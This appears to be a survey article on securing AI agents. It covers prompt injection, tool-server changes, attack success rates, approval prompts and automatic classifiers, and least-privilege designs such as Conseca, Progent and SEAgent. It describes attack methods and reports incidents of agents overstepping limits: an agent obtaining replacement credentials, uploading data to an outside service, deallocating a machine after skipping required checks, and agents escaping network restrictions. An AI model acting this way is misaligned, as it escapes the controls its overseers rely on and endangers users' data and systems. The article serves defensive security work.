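Of the 157 projects, 152 also gave agents several ways to do similar things. An agent might be able to change a file through an editing tool, the shell or a plug-in, and a check on the editing tool doesn't cover the shell. In 123 projects, the researchers identified a risk that an action that needs approval in interactive use could run without approval in another mode, such as an automatic one. They treat these as places that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

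Dai and colleagues examined only each project's files. They didn't test whether a sandbox worked, and a hosted version of the same agent may have protections that the public files don't show. The study therefore doesn't show how many of these agents an attacker could break into. It does suggest that it's not unusual for an agent to have several controls with gaps between them, as the IBM team's two targets did.

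### Tools that change after the review

Developers increasingly connect their agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Anyone can publish one in the public registry, and a locally installed server usually runs with the user's access to files and networks.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined a snapshot of the entire registry taken in August 2026. Kraishan could obtain and scan the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers. The scanner flagged 11.1% of these for a serious weakness. Automatic scanners raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% of them to be real. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to about 7.6%.

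Most of the serious findings involved servers that accepted network connections without proper authentication. The scanner found no tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, but it would have missed well-disguised instructions.

Other measurements give quite different figures. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) analysed 67,057 servers across six registries and identified 833 as vulnerable, about 1.2%. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 running servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. It also reports that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access.

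These studies used different methods and covered different servers, so their figures don't establish a trend. Lacking OAuth is not always a flaw, because a server may use another form of authentication or offer only public information. But all three studies found exploitable weaknesses or likely signs of them. Li and Gao also found that registries do little to check who publishes a server or whether the publisher owns it.

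Kraishan's results on how servers change bear more directly on keeping boundaries correct. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the server kept the same identifiers while its description or destination changed. Many of these changes only reworded the description. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different network host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

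Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a developer who reviews a server only on the day of installation may approve a server that changes later that day. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and how the model should call it, so it does not show when they change. Kraishan suggests that agent software should store a server's address and a fingerprint of its code, and alert the user when either changes. Until this is standard, developers who want these alerts have to build them themselves.

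### What developers say about the work

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of agent products about how they handle risk. All of them worked at IBM, as did the penetration testers, so the interviews don't independently confirm the testers' findings. The study recruited people who had already dealt with such risks, so they are probably more aware of them than most developers. The counts below include only developers who brought up a point in open conversation, and the others may well have agreed.

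Nine developers described the field as too new for established practice or expertise. One reported having "zero resources available" and needing to learn alone. Ten had trouble assessing risks. One reason was that nobody could supply enough realistic test cases. A cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on the machine.

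Of the 35 developers, 12 described a trade-off between setting boundaries and performance. Restricting an agent's tools makes it safer but less useful, and the product team has promised a useful agent. Some developers had nonetheless found limits that barely reduced usefulness. One developer's agent could query a sales database and use Google Search, but was never allowed to combine the two, because confidential sales figures might end up in a search query. Neither tool's own permissions would prevent that kind of leak.

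The most common complaint, from 22 developers, was the amount of engineering work that controls required. The work continued after release because new kinds of prompt injection kept appearing and the controls needed updating. Nine developers mentioned time pressure, especially when models or products changed faster than the team could evaluate new safeguards. This is consistent with Kraishan's description of tool servers, although the developers were mostly talking about their own products.

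Responsibility for failures was often unclear. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability in its code. The team that owned the tool did not consider the fix a priority, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

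## Can the model or the user be relied on to stop a harmful action?

Agent developers often can't list in advance every action they want to forbid, so they leave some decisions until the agent is about to act. They can then rely on the model to refuse a harmful action, or ask the user to approve or reject it. Both take little work to build, since the model and the user are already there. The IBM testers saw both fail. Project owners could approve work on a bug report without seeing all of its text, and a model identified some code as potentially unsafe and then ran it.

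### Training a model to rank its instructions

Model developers try to prevent prompt injection by training the model to rank instructions by source. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. Developers include conflicting instructions in the training examples, such as a system message that forbids sharing passwords and a web page that contains a request for them, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked instruction. Some developers already use an instruction hierarchy, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

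The model learns this ranking, but nothing enforces it. Processors handle a similar problem more strictly. The operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so data an attacker writes there can't run as a program. A language model reads the role labels and the text they apply to as one stream of tokens, and the labels only make some outputs more likely. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a processor bit that works only some of the time.

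Some attacks would work even if the model obeyed the ranking perfectly. A fraudulent invoice might contain no instructions, just the wrong account number. An agent that pays it has followed only its user's instructions, but the money goes to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this point about tool arguments in general and gives it as a reason to doubt that separating instructions from data would be enough.

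Developers also add classifiers, which are models trained to sort material into categories such as harmless and suspicious. A classifier can screen what the agent reads, what it is about to do, or the model's internal activity. Claude Code uses one that Anthropic calls a probe. It scans the result of each tool call, and if the text looks like an injection, the program adds a warning before the model reads it. The suspicious text stays in place, so a false alarm doesn't remove information the agent needs. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers as probabilistic controls and advises developers not to rely on detection alone.

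### How often attacks get through

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the defence they target. These attacks got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although success rates against most of them had been near zero in the original tests.

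Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

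The 0.1% figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. In 23% of those runs, a safety classifier had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it would for an ordinary user. The measured rate also depends on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model, on a test with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and changed conditions.

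Those attacks were set in advance. The Fable 5.1 card also includes an adaptive test with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer Claude models. The results below are for models that reason before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
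|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Fable 5.1, but Shade still broke nearly half the scenarios. Anthropic points out that the test deliberately favours the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk being detected with each attempt. This is a fair point for a private system, but it is less reassuring for a product that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on their own copy first.

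Other late-2026 results are also mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers address GPT-5.6 directly and higher rates when attacks arrive through tools and outside content, the usual route against agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

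### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. An attacker who can send email in bulk can easily make 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap is larger in the Shade results. If each attempt on Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 18.

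The likely reason is that the average combines situations where attacks succeed repeatedly with others where they always fail. In the extreme case, one situation in 1,000 is always vulnerable and the rest never are. An attacker who tries 1,000 times in the same randomly chosen situation then still has only a 0.1% chance of success.

An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because p rises over repeated attempts. Outcomes are also not independent across victims when many agents run the same model. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If outcomes were independent and p = 0.1%, about one agent would follow the email's instructions. If the agents all react the same way, usually none will, but occasionally all thousand will. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, but the second could be a disaster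 for a company that runs all thousand agents.

### The case for an untrusted model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that developers treat the model as an untrusted component, which means making no assumption about whether it will behave well or badly. The aim is a system that would stay secure even if the model were hostile.

Their argument assumes that attackers can insert text into what the model reads. They can do this with any agent that reads email, web pages or public bug reports. They may not be able to do it with an agent that reads only files its owner wrote, though such an agent can still make mistakes.

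The researchers argue that nobody can guarantee what the model will do with that text. A model's behaviour can vary between runs, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can answer differently when an attacker rewords it. They cite a long record of failed defences, first for image-recognition models and then for language models, and conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The latest results make this conjecture less certain than it was in 2025, since attackers now need many more attempts against the best models. But their argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can currently rule out a failure, which the Shade results support.

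The argument also depends on rare failures being serious, which they usually aren't for an agent that suggests restaurants. But when an agent handles payments or production databases, Christodorescu and colleagues argue, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which a 99% reliable check fails.

The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is an average over attacks that people happened to collect, and it doesn't bound what a new attack could achieve. Everyone relies on encryption, which also has a small chance of failure, but cryptographers derive a bound on that chance. Their bound covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

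The final premise is that something outside the model can check its actions. A reference monitor doesn't interpret the attacker's text, so the text can't change its decisions. If these premises hold, developers should enforce their security rules outside the model and treat the model's resistance to attack as extra protection they don't depend on.

The best case for relying on robust models starts by challenging the last premise, which is the weakest. A monitor can enforce only the rules someone has written down. A formal policy language can't express even a rule as simple as "Do not share sensitive data," because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. A capable model may apply that rule more accurately than any monitor that checks a list of permitted destinations. Outside controls also take engineering time and can make the agent slower or less useful.

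Controls outside the model can also fail, as in the OpenAI incident, where agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. OpenAI had switched off some model-level safeguards for those runs. As agents get better at finding such routes, a model that doesn't try to escape may improve security more than another barrier would. On some tests, models now resist every attack. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3%.

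The researchers reply that they also want robust models and object only to relying on them as the sole barrier. They attribute the OpenAI escape to an incomplete implementation that blocked direct connections but not an indirect one. They also claim that with explicit policies, anyone can trace a refusal to a stated rule, engineers can check the policy and its enforcement against a specification, and narrowing the permitted actions never allows something the old policy prohibited.

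Training does not provide that last guarantee. Shade succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, even though Fable 5.1 is newer and did better on the fixed attacks. A developer who switches models can therefore lose protection without changing the agent's code.

The reply is convincing where someone can write the rule. The researchers acknowledge that turning a user's request into a correct policy remains an open problem, and until someone solves it, many decisions will depend on the judgement of a model or a person.

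### Asking the user

An approval prompt pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed action. The user knows what they asked for, and a firewall doesn't have that information. Claude Code originally required approval before running most commands or changing files.

Users approve almost every command that an agent asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so neither number proves that users are careless.

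To test whether users notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, in which people who have approved dozens of harmless requests stop reading them.

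The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

Users also lack information, because an approval prompt usually shows a command whose effect may depend on other layers. The researcher who found the Claude Code leak proposed asking users to approve network diagnostics, but a user who doesn't know that a diagnostic can send data to an outside server might well approve one. The prompt also wouldn't show whether the agent chose the command because of a file the user has never opened.

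Many users bypass some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any program in a particular programming language, which permits almost anything because such a program can start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts that people ignore or click through can create an "illusion of oversight."

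A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need the user's permission. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but demanding, since someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network have to reach outside it.

### Letting a second model approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic decisions. Tools that only read, such as file search, run without a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check, because version control stores earlier versions and lets the user review and undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier unless the user has approved them with a narrow rule.

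The classifier is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the program removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text on a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. But this also leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier has no way to check whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

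In the version that Anthropic describes, the classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage allowed some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On a set of real actions in which agents had gone beyond what their users wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

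When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several miss rates, which come from different tests and different versions of the classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
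| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday errors, but it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The developers of IBM's GitHub assistant made much the same inference when they treated a tag on a bug report as consent to whatever followed.

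Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so adding an ordinary approval prompt after the classifier would have helped very little in this study.

Real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the users or their tasks.

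In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's comparable feature succeeded 5.83% of the time. The test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds, because attempts against Claude models with no such checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

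The argument for treating the model as untrusted also applies to automatic approval, because the approver is a model too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that nobody can prove such an approver will apply the intended policy, and that attackers can design inputs to fool it. Anthropic answers that an attack would have to defeat the probe and the classifier independently. How much this helps depends on how often the two layers miss the same attacks. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 7%, both miss 0.7% when their errors are independent, but up to 7% when the same attacks fool both. Removing tool results from the classifier's input should reduce the overlap, although an attacker who knows the design can still try to make the agent take a harmful action that looks innocent to the classifier.

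Auto mode is a clear improvement for users who had switched off permission checks or approved everything. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for those who read every permission prompt carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Undoing instead of asking

If users must approve each action, they have to decide before seeing the result. The developer can instead make the agent's actions reversible, so that the user can check the finished work and undo any mistakes. A programmer reviewing a completed change can see its overall effect, which is hard to work out from 50 separate commands.

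People seem more willing to object to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a plan because it's clumsy rather than dangerous, so this is evidence that users pay attention to plans, but not that they can spot attacks.

To undo an agent's mistake, someone has to notice it while the old state still exists, and the agent must not be able to destroy that state. Version control preserves committed changes, but some commands discard uncommitted ones. For this reason, Anthropic's auto mode gives its classifier information on whether a project has uncommitted changes before the agent runs a command that could erase them.

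Reversing an action at one layer may also leave its effects at another. If an agent saves a customer list to a shared folder and another program publishes it, deleting the file won't retrieve the published copies. A leaked password is easier to deal with because its owner can replace it. Whether a payment can be recovered depends on the bank and how quickly someone reports it.

Developers can often make an action reversible by adding a step. An agent can propose a code change without merging it, save an email as a draft, or move files to a holding area that empties after 30 days. Each of these leaves one final action, such as sending the email, and the developer can ask the user to review only that action.

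A person should still decide whether to allow some actions, especially those that are hard to undo and would do serious harm if wrong. Examples include sending confidential data to a new recipient, paying a new account, deleting data that has no backup and giving someone administrator access. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but the testers' 17% catch rate early in a session suggests this wouldn't be enough. A useful prompt would state the action's effect, such as "this will send 4,000 customer records to an address outside the company", and go to someone with the knowledge and authority to judge it. The testers saw ordinary command prompts, so their results don't show how much clearer prompts would help.

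### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells a site reliability engineering (SRE) agent that investigates and repairs failures in customers' cloud systems. In Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe how they redesigned the agent in response to four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

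In an early test, the agent's temporary access token for GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. The researcher did, and the agent stored the new credentials for later use. The researcher had therefore approved the decisive step, probably without knowing that the agent was replacing the credentials the system had given it.

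In another case, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have contained customer data. The agent also found a customer's password or key in a code repository. It repeated the secret in its report on the investigation and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it, so the secret was now in two more places where nobody would think to look.

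In the fourth incident, an agent was instructed to make five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its hardware). After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent recalled a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

Mehta and Agarwal concluded that controls within the agent's reach fail, so they moved the controls out of its reach. Code the model writes now runs in a separate small virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default. Tools inside the machine receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. When a tool makes a request, a proxy outside the machine adds the real credential only if the placeholder matches that call, destination and operation. The team is also testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

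None of this would have saved the virtual machine, because the agent had valid authority to deallocate it. For such cases, Microsoft relies on a simple approval rule under which the agent can read freely, a person must approve changes, and deletions are blocked. The product documentation, *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*, also lists read-only access as the default. The rule is safe but crude, since restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. The engineers point out that a person is still operating the system if they have to approve every change.

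They are therefore building a guard that scores each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard could automatically allow a restart of a test machine that has demonstrably stopped responding, but it would hold the deallocation of a machine for review after only three of five checks, even if the action looked harmless. This fits the incident better than a rule about commands, because the command was permissible and was wrong only because evidence was missing.

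However, it is harder to write a fixed rule for judging evidence than for checking a destination, and Mehta and Agarwal's own principles favour deterministic enforcement over a model's judgement. They call this layer the least settled part of the design and give no error rates for it.

An agent shared by several people could become a confused deputy, using its own privileges to do something for a user who isn't allowed to do it. Microsoft therefore sets up the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the user's role, and lets only administrators approve high-privilege actions. An approval prompt that any user could answer would not give this protection.

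A guard or an approver can stop only the actions that reach it. The virtual machine was deallocated through a path that the approval policy didn't cover, and the engineers recently closed another gap that allowed an action blocked in one tool to be carried out through another. In such cases even an attentive administrator can't stop the action, because no prompt appears.

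## Least privilege for an agent whose task changes

A gap in the approval system matters less if the agent has no permission to take the harmful action. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. A developer can work out those permissions in advance for a program with one job, but an agent's job changes with every request.

A permission covers what an agent may access directly, such as a folder it may write to. Its authority covers everything it can bring about, including through other programs. The agent that saved a customer list to a published folder had permission only to write to that folder, but this gave it the authority to publish. Autonomy is what the agent may do without asking. Kim and colleagues make similar distinctions, rating agents separately on how sensitive their data is, which actions they can take, and whether a developer or the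 model decides the order of the steps.

Microsoft's approval rule limited its agent's autonomy but not the agent's permissions. Removing the permission to deallocate virtual machines would have blocked the path the rule missed, but the agent needed that permission for some legitimate tasks.

### The surplus in a fixed grant

Suppose a project assistant has 40 operations for handling bug reports, code, releases and members, and each is necessary for at least one kind of task. If the assistant's permissions are the same for every task, they have to cover all 40 operations. Commenting on a bug report takes only two, opening the report and posting the comment, so the assistant does this task with permission for 38 operations it doesn't need, or 95% of the total.

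Suppose also that eight of the 40 operations could do lasting damage, such as deleting code or adding an administrator, and that the comment task needs none of them. An attacker who hijacks the agent during this task can use all eight under the fixed grant and none under a grant limited to the task.

The attacker could still post a comment anywhere in the project. If the project has 1,000 bug reports, permission to comment covers all of them, though the user meant only one. Tight permissions therefore have to limit which arguments the agent can pass to an operation, as well as which operations it can call, and the right arguments depend on the user's request. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) points out that one function may need different rules for different user intentions, and that whoever writes a fixed policy has to anticipate all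 of those intentions.

### Comment on an issue, then summarise it

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 "that we're done". The least-privilege policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box. It gives no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue.

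By this point, the agent's context may include text from the issue page, where strangers can write. If the agent keeps its old permissions, hostile text could lead it to post another comment in the user's name when it should be summarising. Clearing the context and writing a new policy is secure, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, but the agent loses what it has learned.

The agent could also keep its context and give up the permission to comment. Summarising issue 745 requires only read access, which the agent already has, so the change doesn't let the hostile text trigger any new actions.

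The reverse order, in which the user asks for the summary first, is harder because the agent gets permission to comment after it has read the strangers' text. The permission is legitimate because the user asked for a comment, but that text can influence what the agent writes. The case is harder still if issue 745 depends on another issue and the agent tries to read that one too, because the reason for the extra permission comes from the page.

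Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing policies in languages that support formal reasoning, so that a program can determine how a new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. The program could then treat losing permissions differently from gaining them.

### Four kinds of access control

Security engineers have several established ways of deciding who may do what, and they handle the GitLab case differently.

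| Kind of control | Basis for the decision | Commenting on issue 745 | Switching to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The role an administrator has assigned | A role that allows comments covers every issue in the project | The role stays the same, so the agent can still comment |
| Attribute-based | Properties of the requester, the object and the circumstances | A rule can require issue 745 and a current task of commenting | The permission ends if a trusted component updates the task |
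| Mandatory | Central rules that ordinary users and programs can't loosen | A rule against writing after reading strangers' text could block the comment | Reading remains possible |
| Capability-based | An unforgeable token for a particular object and operation | The agent gets a token for one comment on issue 745 | The agent has used up that token and gets one for reading |

Developers can combine these approaches. Capabilities fit this case best because a token can be as narrow as the task and expire with it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to 1966. But something still has to work out which tokens a user's request calls for. The same paper argues that trusted software outside the agent must make this decision, assign tasks and issue credentials.

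### Whose credentials the agent uses

An outside service usually identifies an agent only by its credential, such as a key or a token. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. A short-lived credential limits how long a stolen copy works, but it does little against an attacker who hijacks the agent while the credential is valid, since one harmful call may take only a second. Expiry also fails if the agent can get a replacement, as Microsoft's agent did when a researcher unwittingly helped it.

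An old authorisation decision can cause the same trouble as an old key. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that initial authorisation. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should need a new check for each request.

An agent that acts under its user's identity can do anything the user can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. The Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, which lets an administrator trace its actions and revoke its access without affecting anyone else. But an agent that serves many people tends to collect every permission any of them might need, which makes it a potential confused deputy.

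The Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The system checks whether the agent is allowed to delete the logs, but not whether the employee is allowed to request it.

Running the agent with the employee's permissions would have protected the logs, but it would probably have prevented the patch too, because the agent exists to do something its users can't do themselves. A better design would give the agent a narrow operation, such as installing an approved patch, and check whether each user may request that operation.

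Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrate a confused deputy among agents. A user installs a third-party web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no permission to use the lock, but it can still open the door through the lock agent, which does what other agents ask. To limit such chains, the Directorate recommends that delegated permissions expire and that the system record who granted them.

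Identity checks are less useful against prompt injection because the agent is working for a legitimate user, and the attacker exploits that user's permissions. Limiting the agent to what the user's task requires can still block the attacker's action.

### Conseca: a policy written from trusted information

People can't write a new policy by hand for every request, so several research systems use a language model to write the policies. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents one such system, called Conseca.

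The agent's developer first decides which information to trust. In the prototype, trusted information includes the user's name, the date, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. When a request arrives, a language model reads it along with the trusted information and the tool documentation, and writes a policy. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code checks every proposed action against these rules. If the code blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

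In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and reply to the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email from her account to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids deletion. Text in an email can't change these rules because the policy model never reads the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain hidden instructions, so developers have to be careful about what they trust.

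Conseca was tested on 20 file and email tasks using the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the security test, a planted email asked the recipient to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

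A test with one planted email is too small to measure an attack rate, but the exception shows that a policy model can't reliably set permissions when the user leaves the choice of action to an email the model has no access to.

### Progent: permissions that grow only with approval

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, can update its policy as the agent learns more.

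1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments.
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each call, the language model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
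4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old one.
5. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it allows nothing new. Otherwise, the policy needs approval from a person or from a setting the user has chosen.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Replacing P with P′ narrows the policy if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The solver checks this by looking for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. Between approvals, the policy can only narrow, so A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …. In the GitLab case, giving up permission to comment narrows the policy, while gaining permission to read a linked issue expands it.

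*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result could lead Progent to loosen its rules during an update. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but an approver can still accept the change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in tool results. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

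In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, not how much the guarantee added. Without any updates to the first policy, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the review might not be much work, but the reviewer would have to be far more careful than the testers in Anthropic's study.

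### SEAgent: central rules about where information came from

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework in which people write the rules in advance, so the rules don't depend on a model's reading of each request. People also label each tool according to whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. A language model can suggest these labels for a person to correct. Agents and databases get simpler labels.

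As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another. Before each tool call, it checks the paths in the graph against its rules. For example, one rule blocks a write or execute action of at least moderate sensitivity if the agent has already received unchecked information from an external tool. Another rule, which would have kept the front door locked, stops an unverified agent from reaching a sensitive tool, even through a trusted agent.

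SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request. A separate memory component brings back earlier material that the next request needs, along with its place in the graph. This is a compromise between keeping the whole context and discarding all of it.

SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let through an action that should be blocked. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default.

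On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on another benchmark, InjecAgent, either. But Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different benchmarks, so their results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish under the rules that stopped every attack. Rules this strict could easily block legitimate work, such as commenting on issue 745 after reading it, if the comment tool counted as moderately sensitive.

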